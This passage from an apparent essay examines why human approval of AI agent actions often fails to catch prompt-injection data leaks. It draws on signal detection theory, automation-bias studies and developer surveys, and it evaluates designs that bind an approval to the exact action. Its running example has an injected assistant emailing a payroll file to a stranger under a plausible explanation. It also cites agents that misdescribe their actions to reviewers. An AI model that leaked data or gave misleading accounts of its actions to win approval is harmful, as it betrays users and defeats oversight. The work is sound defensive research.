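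Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes two reasons for missing a target. A person may have low sensitivity, which means they cannot tell targets from harmless items very well, or a strict criterion, which means they demand a lot of evidence before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people mainly adopt a stricter criterion, while their sensitivity stays about the same.

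To some extent they are right to. Suppose a fraction p of requests are attacks, and the reviewer notices something about the current request, such as an unfamiliar recipient. The evidence ratio is the probability of seeing that sign in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless request. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this request is an attack are

evidence ratio × p / (1 − p)

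Denying the request is worthwhile when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging, the reviewer should deny only when

evidence ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor grows as attacks become rarer, and the second shrinks as leaks become more costly.

Suppose Dana's assistant wants to email an address she has never written to. If 60% of attacks involve such an address but only 3% of harmless emails do, the evidence ratio is 20. A false alarm costs her $10 in lost work, and a leak costs $1,000. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the threshold is 999 × 0.01, or about 10, so she should deny the email even though there is only about a 2% chance that it is an attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the threshold is about 100, so she should allow the email even though the evidence ratio is still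 20.

A reviewer who always applied this rule would still miss many attacks. The table assumes the same costs and a reviewer who would be right 84% of the time if half of all requests were attacks. (In technical terms, the evidence follows two normal distributions with equal spread, whose means lie two standard deviations apart.)

| Share of requests that are attacks | Evidence ratio needed to deny | Attacks caught | Harmless requests denied |
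|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as perceptive as the one in the top row and is not being lazy. Given these losses, catching only 10% of attacks minimizes the total loss for a reviewer with evidence of that quality.

Telling reviewers to take leaks more seriously has a drawback too, because they deny more harmless requests. If a leak costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold for one attack in 1,000 drops to 0.1. The reviewer then catches 98% of attacks but denies 56% of harmless requests, and few people would keep using an agent that was blocked so often. Better evidence lets reviewers catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. With the original costs and one attack in 1,000, doubling the distance between the two distributions raises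 the catch rate from 44% to 92% and lowers the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 0.5%.

Reviewers probably don't weigh the harm from each kind of mistake the way their employers would. Wrongly denying a request immediately delays Dana's own work. A leaked payroll file harms her colleagues and the firm, perhaps months later, and people may never trace it to her approval. If she acts as though a leak were a tenth as harmful as it is, her threshold rises tenfold and her catch rate drops from 44% to 10%, just as if attacks had become ten times rarer.

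In this account, habituation mainly reduces sensitivity, because a reviewer who no longer reads the recipient's address has no evidence to weigh. Rarity also reduces the evidence people collect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

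### The time it takes to read every request

Collecting evidence about each request takes time. Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. If a developer gets 100 requests a day and spends 33 seconds on each, which is enough to read the command, check where it sends data and consider whether the task needs it, the reviews take 55 minutes. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within about 1.5 seconds. At that speed, the same 100 requests would take two and a half minutes.

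The extra reading time is harder to justify when attacks are rarer. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the developer sees one every ten working days and spends just over nine hours reading in between. At $60 an hour, that is $550 per attack. If careful reading raises the catch rate from 10% to 90% and a leak costs $1,000, the reading prevents $800 of damage per attack on average, which is $250 more than it costs. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the reading costs $5,500 per attack and prevents the same $800 of damage.

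Careful reading is worth it in both cases if a leak would cost $100,000. A developer who approves requests without reading them carefully may be making a sensible choice in a repository that contains nothing secret. But the developer carries that habit to the next repository, where the agent may have access to a customer database.

### What a 97% approval rate does and doesn't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, they were accepting 97%. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users are approving prompts by reflex. It could also mean that most of the requests were harmless and users were right to approve them.

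The objection is largely correct about the requests. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In a test described in its March article, the approval classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the company counts those blocks as false alarms. It had only 52 examples of dangerous actions from real sessions, gathered from cases where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Because dangerous requests are so rare, the approval rate can't show how many of them users catch.

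The rise from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret. Users went from denying about one request in 14 to one in 33. Better models could explain this, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives people less to refuse, but so could habit or growing trust. Allow rules may have lowered the approval rate for the remaining requests, because they mostly remove requests that people would have approved anyway. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic hasn't said whether it calculated the two figures in the same way, so little can be concluded from a change of four points.

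Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they are willing to refuse, but it is much weaker evidence that they neglect individual commands. People reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger, and changing course is easy at that stage. A plan also arrives at a natural pause and is written for someone to read. Even a perfectly attentive developer would therefore reject far more plans than commands.

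A fairer test would compare people's responses to requests that differ in how often they signal real danger. Akhawe and Felt's browser data come close to this. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and people clicked through only 7% to 23% of them, depending on the browser and the type of warning. SSL warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and people clicked through 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The warnings also differed in design, and Firefox remembered exceptions that Chrome asked about again, so reliability doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, people heeded most of the reliable warnings, which suggests they weren't ignoring warnings indiscriminately.

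Those results are encouraging for warnings, but not for approval gates. A browser displays a malware warning only after something has identified the site as dangerous. An approval gate may pause every shell command or outgoing email, whether or not anything has flagged it as suspicious. Because nearly all of its requests are harmless, the gate is closer to the SSL warning, and people treat it like one.

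So the objection does defend the users, but it doesn't show that requiring their approval stops attacks. Their approvals may be reasonable almost every time, but Anthropic's testers still let through most of the clearly dangerous commands. An attacker needs only one mistaken approval, on a request that arrives among hundreds that deserved approval.

### Developers who read the code but not the action

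Many programmers say they often approve some agent actions without close review, even though they are used to checking work before they accept it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey led from North Carolina State University, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% (64 of 105) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

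In the survey, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any of the seven types of action covered. The lowest share was 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Stopping exfiltration calls for the opposite priority, because an agent often already has permission to read the private data, as Dana's assistant does. The outbound action is then the only step that anyone gets to review.

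Developers who knew about the risks of agents reported less careful review. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how carefully they reviewed. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

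The survey doesn't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless. It took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first, and only 46 people said they knew of no incident. All the answers are developers' own accounts of their habits. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. They didn't ask about allow rules, so two people who gave the same answer may face very different requests.

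Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, less often approved four types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful code reviewers did not show the same difference, which is evidence against the other possibility, that people who read diffs are more careful in general.

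The survey also asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The research on rare targets would predict this, since misunderstandings happen often and people look for the problems they usually find.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent, since 57% said they monitor its output and intervene when necessary. Monitoring can work well for code, because a developer who spots a bad change can undo it. But an upload may finish before anyone sees it in the output. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would be unlikely to discover the leak later.

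## Automation bias: trusting the agent's own account

Tired reviewers approve dangerous requests without reading them, but even a reviewer who reads every word may approve one because she believes the sensible explanation that comes with it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's statements or proposals instead of checking other evidence. Suppose Dana's assistant describes the payroll email as "Sending the payroll file to the external accountant to settle the invoice". Dana may read that carefully, find it reasonable and click allow, although the address belongs to a stranger.

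Fewer requests might help a tired reviewer pay attention again, but would help Dana much less, because Dana is already paying attention to the wrong thing.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists studied automation bias in pilots and control-room operators long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews that research and describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't point it out. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's advice when it is wrong. A related term, complacency, means checking an automated system less often than one should, so that its failures are missed. Complacency appears when other work competes for a person's attention, as it does for almost everyone who uses an agent.

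In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a usually reliable computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

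Approving a leak is closest to a commission error, since an approval request amounts to a recommendation to say yes. Dana is worse off than the students because she sees only what the request displays, while they always had the gauges. The request may also have been designed to convince her, unlike the cockpit aid's mistakes.

A less reliable agent wouldn't solve the problem by keeping people alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and training or instructions can't prevent it.

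### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

In the cockpit experiment, the gauges were separate from the aid, so participants could use them to catch the aid's mistakes. With an AI agent, the reviewer often relies on an explanation written by the same model that a planted instruction has misled. The model can mislead the reviewer without lying. If it has taken the instruction as part of its job, its explanation will sound like any other description of the job.

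The evidence ratio from the previous section shows how little such an explanation should count. Suppose 99% of harmless requests and 95% of attacks come with a sensible explanation, because the same model writes the explanations for both. The ratio for a sensible explanation is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar address had a ratio of 20, and Dana needed a ratio above 10 to deny the email. If the two signs are independent, the combined ratio is 20 × 0.96, or about 19, and she should still deny it. But if she assumes that only one attack in five would come with a sensible explanation, she will multiply 20 by about 0.2, get 4, and allow the email.

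People are less inclined to check an AI system's work at all after it has done well. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their coding experiment, people said they checked an AI system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A student in the experiment by Li and colleagues checked only the first few results and, when those matched, trusted the rest.

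An agent that has summarised 500 inboxes correctly will probably summarise the next one correctly too, so its track record is a reasonable way to judge the risk of ordinary mistakes. It is a poor way to judge the risk of prompt injection, because if none of those inboxes contained a planted instruction, the 500 successes provide almost no evidence of what the agent does when it reads one.

### Confidence after the wrong checks

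People who miss a problem in an agent's work are often sure that they haven't. Dissanayake and colleagues asked their 36 programmers to rate their confidence in each finished program. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a programmer left a hidden fault in place, the programmer rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of the study's two rounds, confidence averaged 4.30 when programmers had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had missed it, so the ratings gave almost no indication of whether the fault was still there.

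Most of these people had done some checking. The table shows where the 43 attempts failed.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automated check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

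In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Some people instead asked the agent to check its own code, which does not provide an independent judgement. The instructions warned participants that the automated check covered only basic functions, yet one said he assumed the solution was correct once the tests passed.

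An approval request prompts the same kind of general check. Dana can confirm that the file name is spelled correctly, the email is polite and the explanation matches the attachment, but none of these checks would reveal that the instruction came from a stranger.

After seeing their first-round results, the programmers fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second round, up from 28%. They targeted their checks better but did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. This is weak evidence that feedback helps, since practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

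Expertise helped less when the agent itself was compromised. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed something wrong slightly less often than other participants under all three kinds of warning. The gaps were only three or four percentage points, too small to show that expertise does harm, but there was no sign that it protected people. Participants with high confidence in their own ability to spot AI problems noticed at nearly the same rate as those with low confidence, between 8% and 9%.

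Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the result but trust the process behind it, which would fit both experiments. Programming skill helps reviewers find faults in code, but it doesn't help much if the code is fine and the agent is also doing something else.

### Clearer displays of the agent's claims

One natural response is to show people more of what the agent did and make it easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart in the browser held two.

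For the final study, the researchers built a new display. It listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Each entry linked to the relevant screenshot or line in the log. Twelve employees of a large technology company then judged finished tasks, half of them with the new display and half with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

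| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of accepted errors, calculated from the published averages, make the result look worse than the researchers' summary of "no meaningful effect" on accuracy. People caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary log. The display's small advantage came from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the log. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it when they used the new display.

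With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

The check marks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the log wrongly listed as met still got a green check. A real system that generated such marks from the agent's log would have the same flaw, because it would make the agent's own account look like the result of an inspection.

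An orderly process can be just as misleading. In the second study, which compared three ways of summarising the agent's work, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the steps seemed reasonable. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a leak would look orderly in a flowchart that showed the agent reading the inbox, finding the payroll file and sending the email.

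Safety warnings can also increase trust. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who noticed nothing wrong often reported trusting the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. One said that the alert had improved his "overall sense of safety". He reasonably took the warning as a sign of a well-made product, but it gave him no reason to trust the particular answer he was looking at.

### Watching only where the agent goes

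Overseeing an agent also changes what people look at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) studied websites with dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could stop a recording or let it continue, which counted as approval. They had to notice when outside content was steering the agent toward something they didn't want, as reviewers must when a website contains planted instructions, although the websites in this study had none.

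Oversight looked fairly successful. In ten of the 16 tasks, people watching the agent avoided the trap more often than people working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two.

Much of that success was due to the agent, however. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People overseeing it avoided each of those 11 traps at least 90% of the time, but they avoided the five that Operator had asked about much less reliably.

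| Trap | Avoided, working alone | Avoided, overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Data-sharing box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each figure comes from only about ten to twelve people, so the drop in the last row could easily be due to chance. Four of the five rates rose, and people often succeeded by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That habit is useful at an approval gate. But the five traps most closely resemble an approval gate, because the agent's own defences had failed and a person had to decide, and in three of them at least half the people still failed.

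Tang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to people focusing too narrowly on the steps the agent took. People reported seeing no dark pattern 66% of the time when they watched the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest item.

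Guesses like that weaken the simple remedy of removing the agent's explanation and showing only the action. Without an explanation, Dana may come up with a charitable one herself, and it won't be any better founded than the agent's.

### Which cues a dangerous request can satisfy

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The table lists the cues the practitioners said they used, with an assessment of whether a request caused by a planted instruction could satisfy each one.

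| Cue | What people reported | Can an injected request satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The action only reads | 98.1% more likely to allow | Yes. Fetching a web page can carry data out in the address |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% more likely to allow | Yes, if the environment still permits outside connections |
| Access has clear bounds | 81.3% more likely to allow | Yes. One file going to one address is a narrow request |
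| The tool or vendor is trusted | 57.0% more likely to allow | Yes. The request comes from the same trusted agent |
| The action doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less likely to allow | Sometimes, if the task already involves sending things |
| The request is unexpected | 63.6% look more closely | Sometimes, for the same reason |

The four most reassuring cues relate to how much damage an honest but clumsy agent could do. They protect well against mistakes such as deleting a folder, but offer little protection against exfiltration, because a small, ordinary-looking action can leak data without changing anything on the user's machine.

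Whether an action fits the task is the best cue on the list, because the reviewer knows the task and the attacker may not. Dana asked for a summary, which doesn't require sending anything to anyone. But the cue loses most of its value if she judges the fit from the agent's description of what it is doing. When an agent proposes deleting something, one interviewee asks it why. That is a sensible question if the agent is confused, but an agent misled by planted text would base its answer on that text.

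General suspicion of agents doesn't seem to ensure careful review. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents always do what they claim, yet 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read less of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and the true share is probably lower because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

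Salerno and colleagues also found that 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. Denying access would remove one of the conditions for exfiltration, and it is better protection than any amount of careful reading. Dana can't follow such a rule because her assistant needs access to her mail to summarise it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

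Explanations can reduce overreliance if they save people work in checking the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, where the AI's answer took effort to check, explanations that made checking easier led people to accept fewer wrong answers. The alerts in Li and colleagues' experiment likewise helped more where checking was easy.

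By that standard, "to settle the invoice" is a bad explanation, because Dana would have to investigate the invoice to check it. A better request would show her that the firm has never written to this address, and that the instruction to send the file came from an email she received this morning, not from her. She could verify both facts in seconds, and either might make her refuse. These facts have to come from a trusted part of the software instead of the agent.

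The agent's own words sometimes expose an attack, as they did for about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions in Gray Swan's competition. A reviewer should therefore take an odd explanation seriously, but give much less weight to a smooth one, because the rest of those harmful actions came with smooth explanations.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited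 more than others.

Approval software could ask the reviewer who should receive a payroll file before it displays the agent's chosen recipient. If she answers "nobody", or names her accountant and the address doesn't match, the software can catch the leak without relying on her to notice a strange address. She would be answering from her own intentions, before the agent's account could influence her. No published experiment appears to have tested this on requests caused by prompt injection.

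If answering the question took 20 seconds, a developer with 100 requests a day would spend 33 minutes on it, and would probably soon start typing anything that dismissed the prompt. The question makes more sense for the occasional email with a private file attached.

It would also produce false alarms, because people don't always know in advance what they will want. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found, adding dishes to an order once they had read the menu. An agent may also have a good reason to write to someone Dana hadn't thought of. If its action doesn't match her answer, she should look again, and she would need a way to learn the reason without asking the agent.

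## Showing the reviewer the action that will run

A reviewer can only judge what the approval request shows her. If Dana's assistant could describe the payroll email as a routine reply to a supplier, she would approve it as often as she approves real replies to suppliers. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see, so a convincing false description could reduce the share of exfiltration attempts that reviewers catch to about 3%, however carefully they read.

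An approval request must therefore describe the action that the software is about to take, and the software must then run exactly that action. Researchers have shown that the approval dialogs of real agents can misdescribe an action.

The same failure has happened without an AI agent. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) describes the theft of about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wallet needed approval from several people. According to Bybit (2025), the attacker used a developer's stolen credentials to get into the systems of Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and deceived the signers into approving a malicious transaction. Bybit's chief executive said that all the signers saw the correct address on their screens, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

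The signatures were valid for the transaction that ran, so the second requirement was met but the first was not. Having several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same false display. They also had a second display, on the hardware device that holds the signing keys, but an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they hadn't verified the full details there.

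### How binding works

To meet both requirements, a trusted component that the agent can't control has to write the request and run the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that does this in *Approve What, Exactly?*. It would handle Dana's payroll email as follows.

1. The assistant sends its tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. Only the gateway can send email, so the assistant has no other way out.
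2. The gateway turns the call into a record of the tool, the recipients, the attachment and every other argument. It puts them in a standard form and rejects any argument it doesn't recognise.
3. It computes a digest of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
4. It writes the approval request from the record and displays it on Dana's phone, with every recipient in the title. The assistant's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
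5. If Dana approves, a key stored on her phone signs the digest together with a code that works only once.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the email from its stored record.

If the assistant submits the email with a different recipient, the new digest doesn't match the one Dana signed, so the gateway refuses the call and the changed email needs a new request. European rules for online payments similarly require the payer's approval code to be tied to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

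If a record contains only a file's name, the agent could change the file's contents after Dana approves. *Authorization Boundaries*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, includes an example record for publishing a makeup quiz that avoids this problem by including a digest of the questions. The record also contains the student's number, the opening and closing times, and conditions that must still hold, such as nobody having attempted the quiz yet.

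Even an unchanged call can have a different effect by the time it runs. Dana might approve an email to a mailing list, and someone might then add an outside address to the list before the email goes out. Zhang (2026), in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, tested this with 1,377 actions proposed by language models. When the approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposed actions had an unsafe effect broader than the one the user had approved. Zhang's alternative works out the effect in advance, has the user approve it, and checks it again just before execution. It let none of the unsafe effects through. The 7.8% comes from four controlled settings in which things could change between approval and execution, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in an office.

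Asking again after every change adds requests, and reviewers already get too many. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the repetition by cancelling only the parts of an approval that depend on what changed. If a new fare for one passenger exceeds the user's limit, the system asks about that passenger and keeps the approval for the other. This works better for bookings than for outbound data. It may be fine to send the payroll file to the accountant but to nobody else, so changing the recipient should also cancel the approval of the attachment.

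Many toolkits for building agents don't, by default, bind an approval to the action the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed, and the other four allowed the action to change after a person had approved it. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when the agent resumes. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state allowed an approved action to run twice. A careful developer can close several of these gaps. The audit didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

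### Two designs and what they assume

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the overall goal "consent integrity" and applies it to coding agents. A trusted component must write the approval request from the real action and include the facts that matter for security. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer the request, and no other action may run under the approval.

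With shell commands, the hard part is including the facts that matter, because a command can start a program whose effects aren't visible in the command's text. No software can work out what every command will do, so Weng settles for a weaker guarantee. The component states any danger it recognises and marks whatever it can't classify as uninspectable, instead of presenting it as safe.

Weng tested a prototype on two public catalogues written by other people. One lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other gives examples of normal use. The table is calculated from the published results.

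| What the prototype did | 1,330 abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and stated a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command run without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Weng's main result is that the prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but about two thirds of those flags meant only that it couldn't determine what the command would do. Abuses were about 0.7 times as likely as ordinary commands to get this kind of flag, so by these figures it should make a reviewer slightly less suspicious. A flag that states a danger is more useful, because abuses were about 3.4 times as likely as ordinary commands to get one.

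The catalogues somewhat exaggerate the problem. The catalogue of normal use covers more than 6,500 tools and counts each example once, while most developers run a few familiar commands repeatedly. The abuses involve common programs, which are more likely to be on the prototype's list of trusted tools, and every abuse that ran without the prototype asking for approval used a trusted tool. Weng could shorten that list to let fewer abuses through, but the prototype would then ask about ordinary commands even more often. Weng concludes that a checker that only inspects commands as they are about to run can't avoid this trade-off.

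The prototype also checks that the approved command is the one that runs, and it refused all three substitutions in a small test. But Weng assumed the parts that would stop an agent from bypassing the checker or tampering with the display, and did not build them.

Kodathala and colleagues built those parts. Their gateway's task is also easier with email or payments, because each field, such as the recipient, has a defined meaning, whereas a shell command could be almost anything. For Dana's assistant, their design largely avoids the problem Weng ran into, but a coding agent with a command line would still face it.

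They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an action sent for approval runs only if the user approved that action or a standing permission that covers it. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody but the user can register the first approval key in the user's name.
- The page that displays the request is honest, because the phone's key signs the digest without displaying what it stands for.
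- The person decides from the facts in the request, not from the agent's explanation.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The assumption about an honest page failed at Bybit. The assumption about the person is psychological, so no proof can settle it, and research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt it.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, with an agent that lied about what it was doing. When the agent wrote the approval request, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When the gateway wrote it, only 3% succeeded against a simulated reviewer who compared the displayed action with the task. Against a simulated reviewer who believed the agent's explanation, the rate stayed at 54%, but it fell to 5% when the explanation was removed from the screen. No people took part, so these figures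 largely reflect how the researchers programmed the reviewers. They are still a good reason to leave out the agent's explanation, such as "to settle the invoice".

The same paper tested 15 language models as reviewers. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's version. In one case, the agent had added a recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the gateway's version, which listed both recipients. The models refused no harmless requests based on the agent's description, but they refused 16% based on the gateway's version, mostly because it showed placeholder text in the test messages that the description had hidden. Excluding the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would be about 2%. These results show that the gateway's version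 contains enough information to catch most of the attacks, but they don't show whether a busy person would use it.

### Four ways to display a request

The best evidence on how people respond comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who varied how much information the request displayed. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each person allowed or denied 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half the requests were dangerous, and the volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

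The first display gave a short description of the action, as many products do. The second added the exact arguments. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but added a one- or two-sentence description of the action's consequence, linked to the events behind it. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's instructions.

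The log matters because some requests look harmless on their own. For example, an agent may copy forbidden invoice details into a report and then ask to send the report to an approved auditor.

| Display | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
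| Exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Stated consequence with linked evidence | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. They approved dangerous requests less often with the full log than with the short description, by 22.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 12 points or somewhat more, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither of the two steps between the short description and the full log had a clear effect on its own.

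The benefit of the last step is uncertain. People who saw the stated consequence approved ten fewer dangerous requests than people who saw the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, a range that includes no effect. Hossain and colleagues also didn't preregister the study (publicly commit to their analysis beforehand), and they describe the results as exploratory. A designer can be fairly confident that reviewers need the facts, but much less confident that arranging them this way works better than a log.

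The stated consequence saved reviewers about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Workload was about the same for these two fuller displays, and both were much more demanding than the short description.

People also denied more harmless requests as the displays became fuller, so some of the extra catches could have come from greater suspicion. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many. If people with the short description had simply become suspicious enough to deny 14.2% of harmless requests, as people with the fullest display did, they would have caught about 57% of the dangerous ones instead of 45%. People with the fullest display caught 75.8%. By this estimate, suspicion accounts for about 12 points of the improvement, and a better ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones accounts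 for the other 19.

Volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the stated consequence than with the log. This is encouraging, because the clearer display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made people more confident in wrong answers they accepted. But every consequence that Hossain's volunteers read was correct. The researchers say the next study should include wrong or incomplete statements to test whether people notice.

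Stating the consequence did not help when the danger depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest displays. A short statement may leave out too many of those steps, but 30 decisions per display are too few to be sure.

### The monitor behind the display

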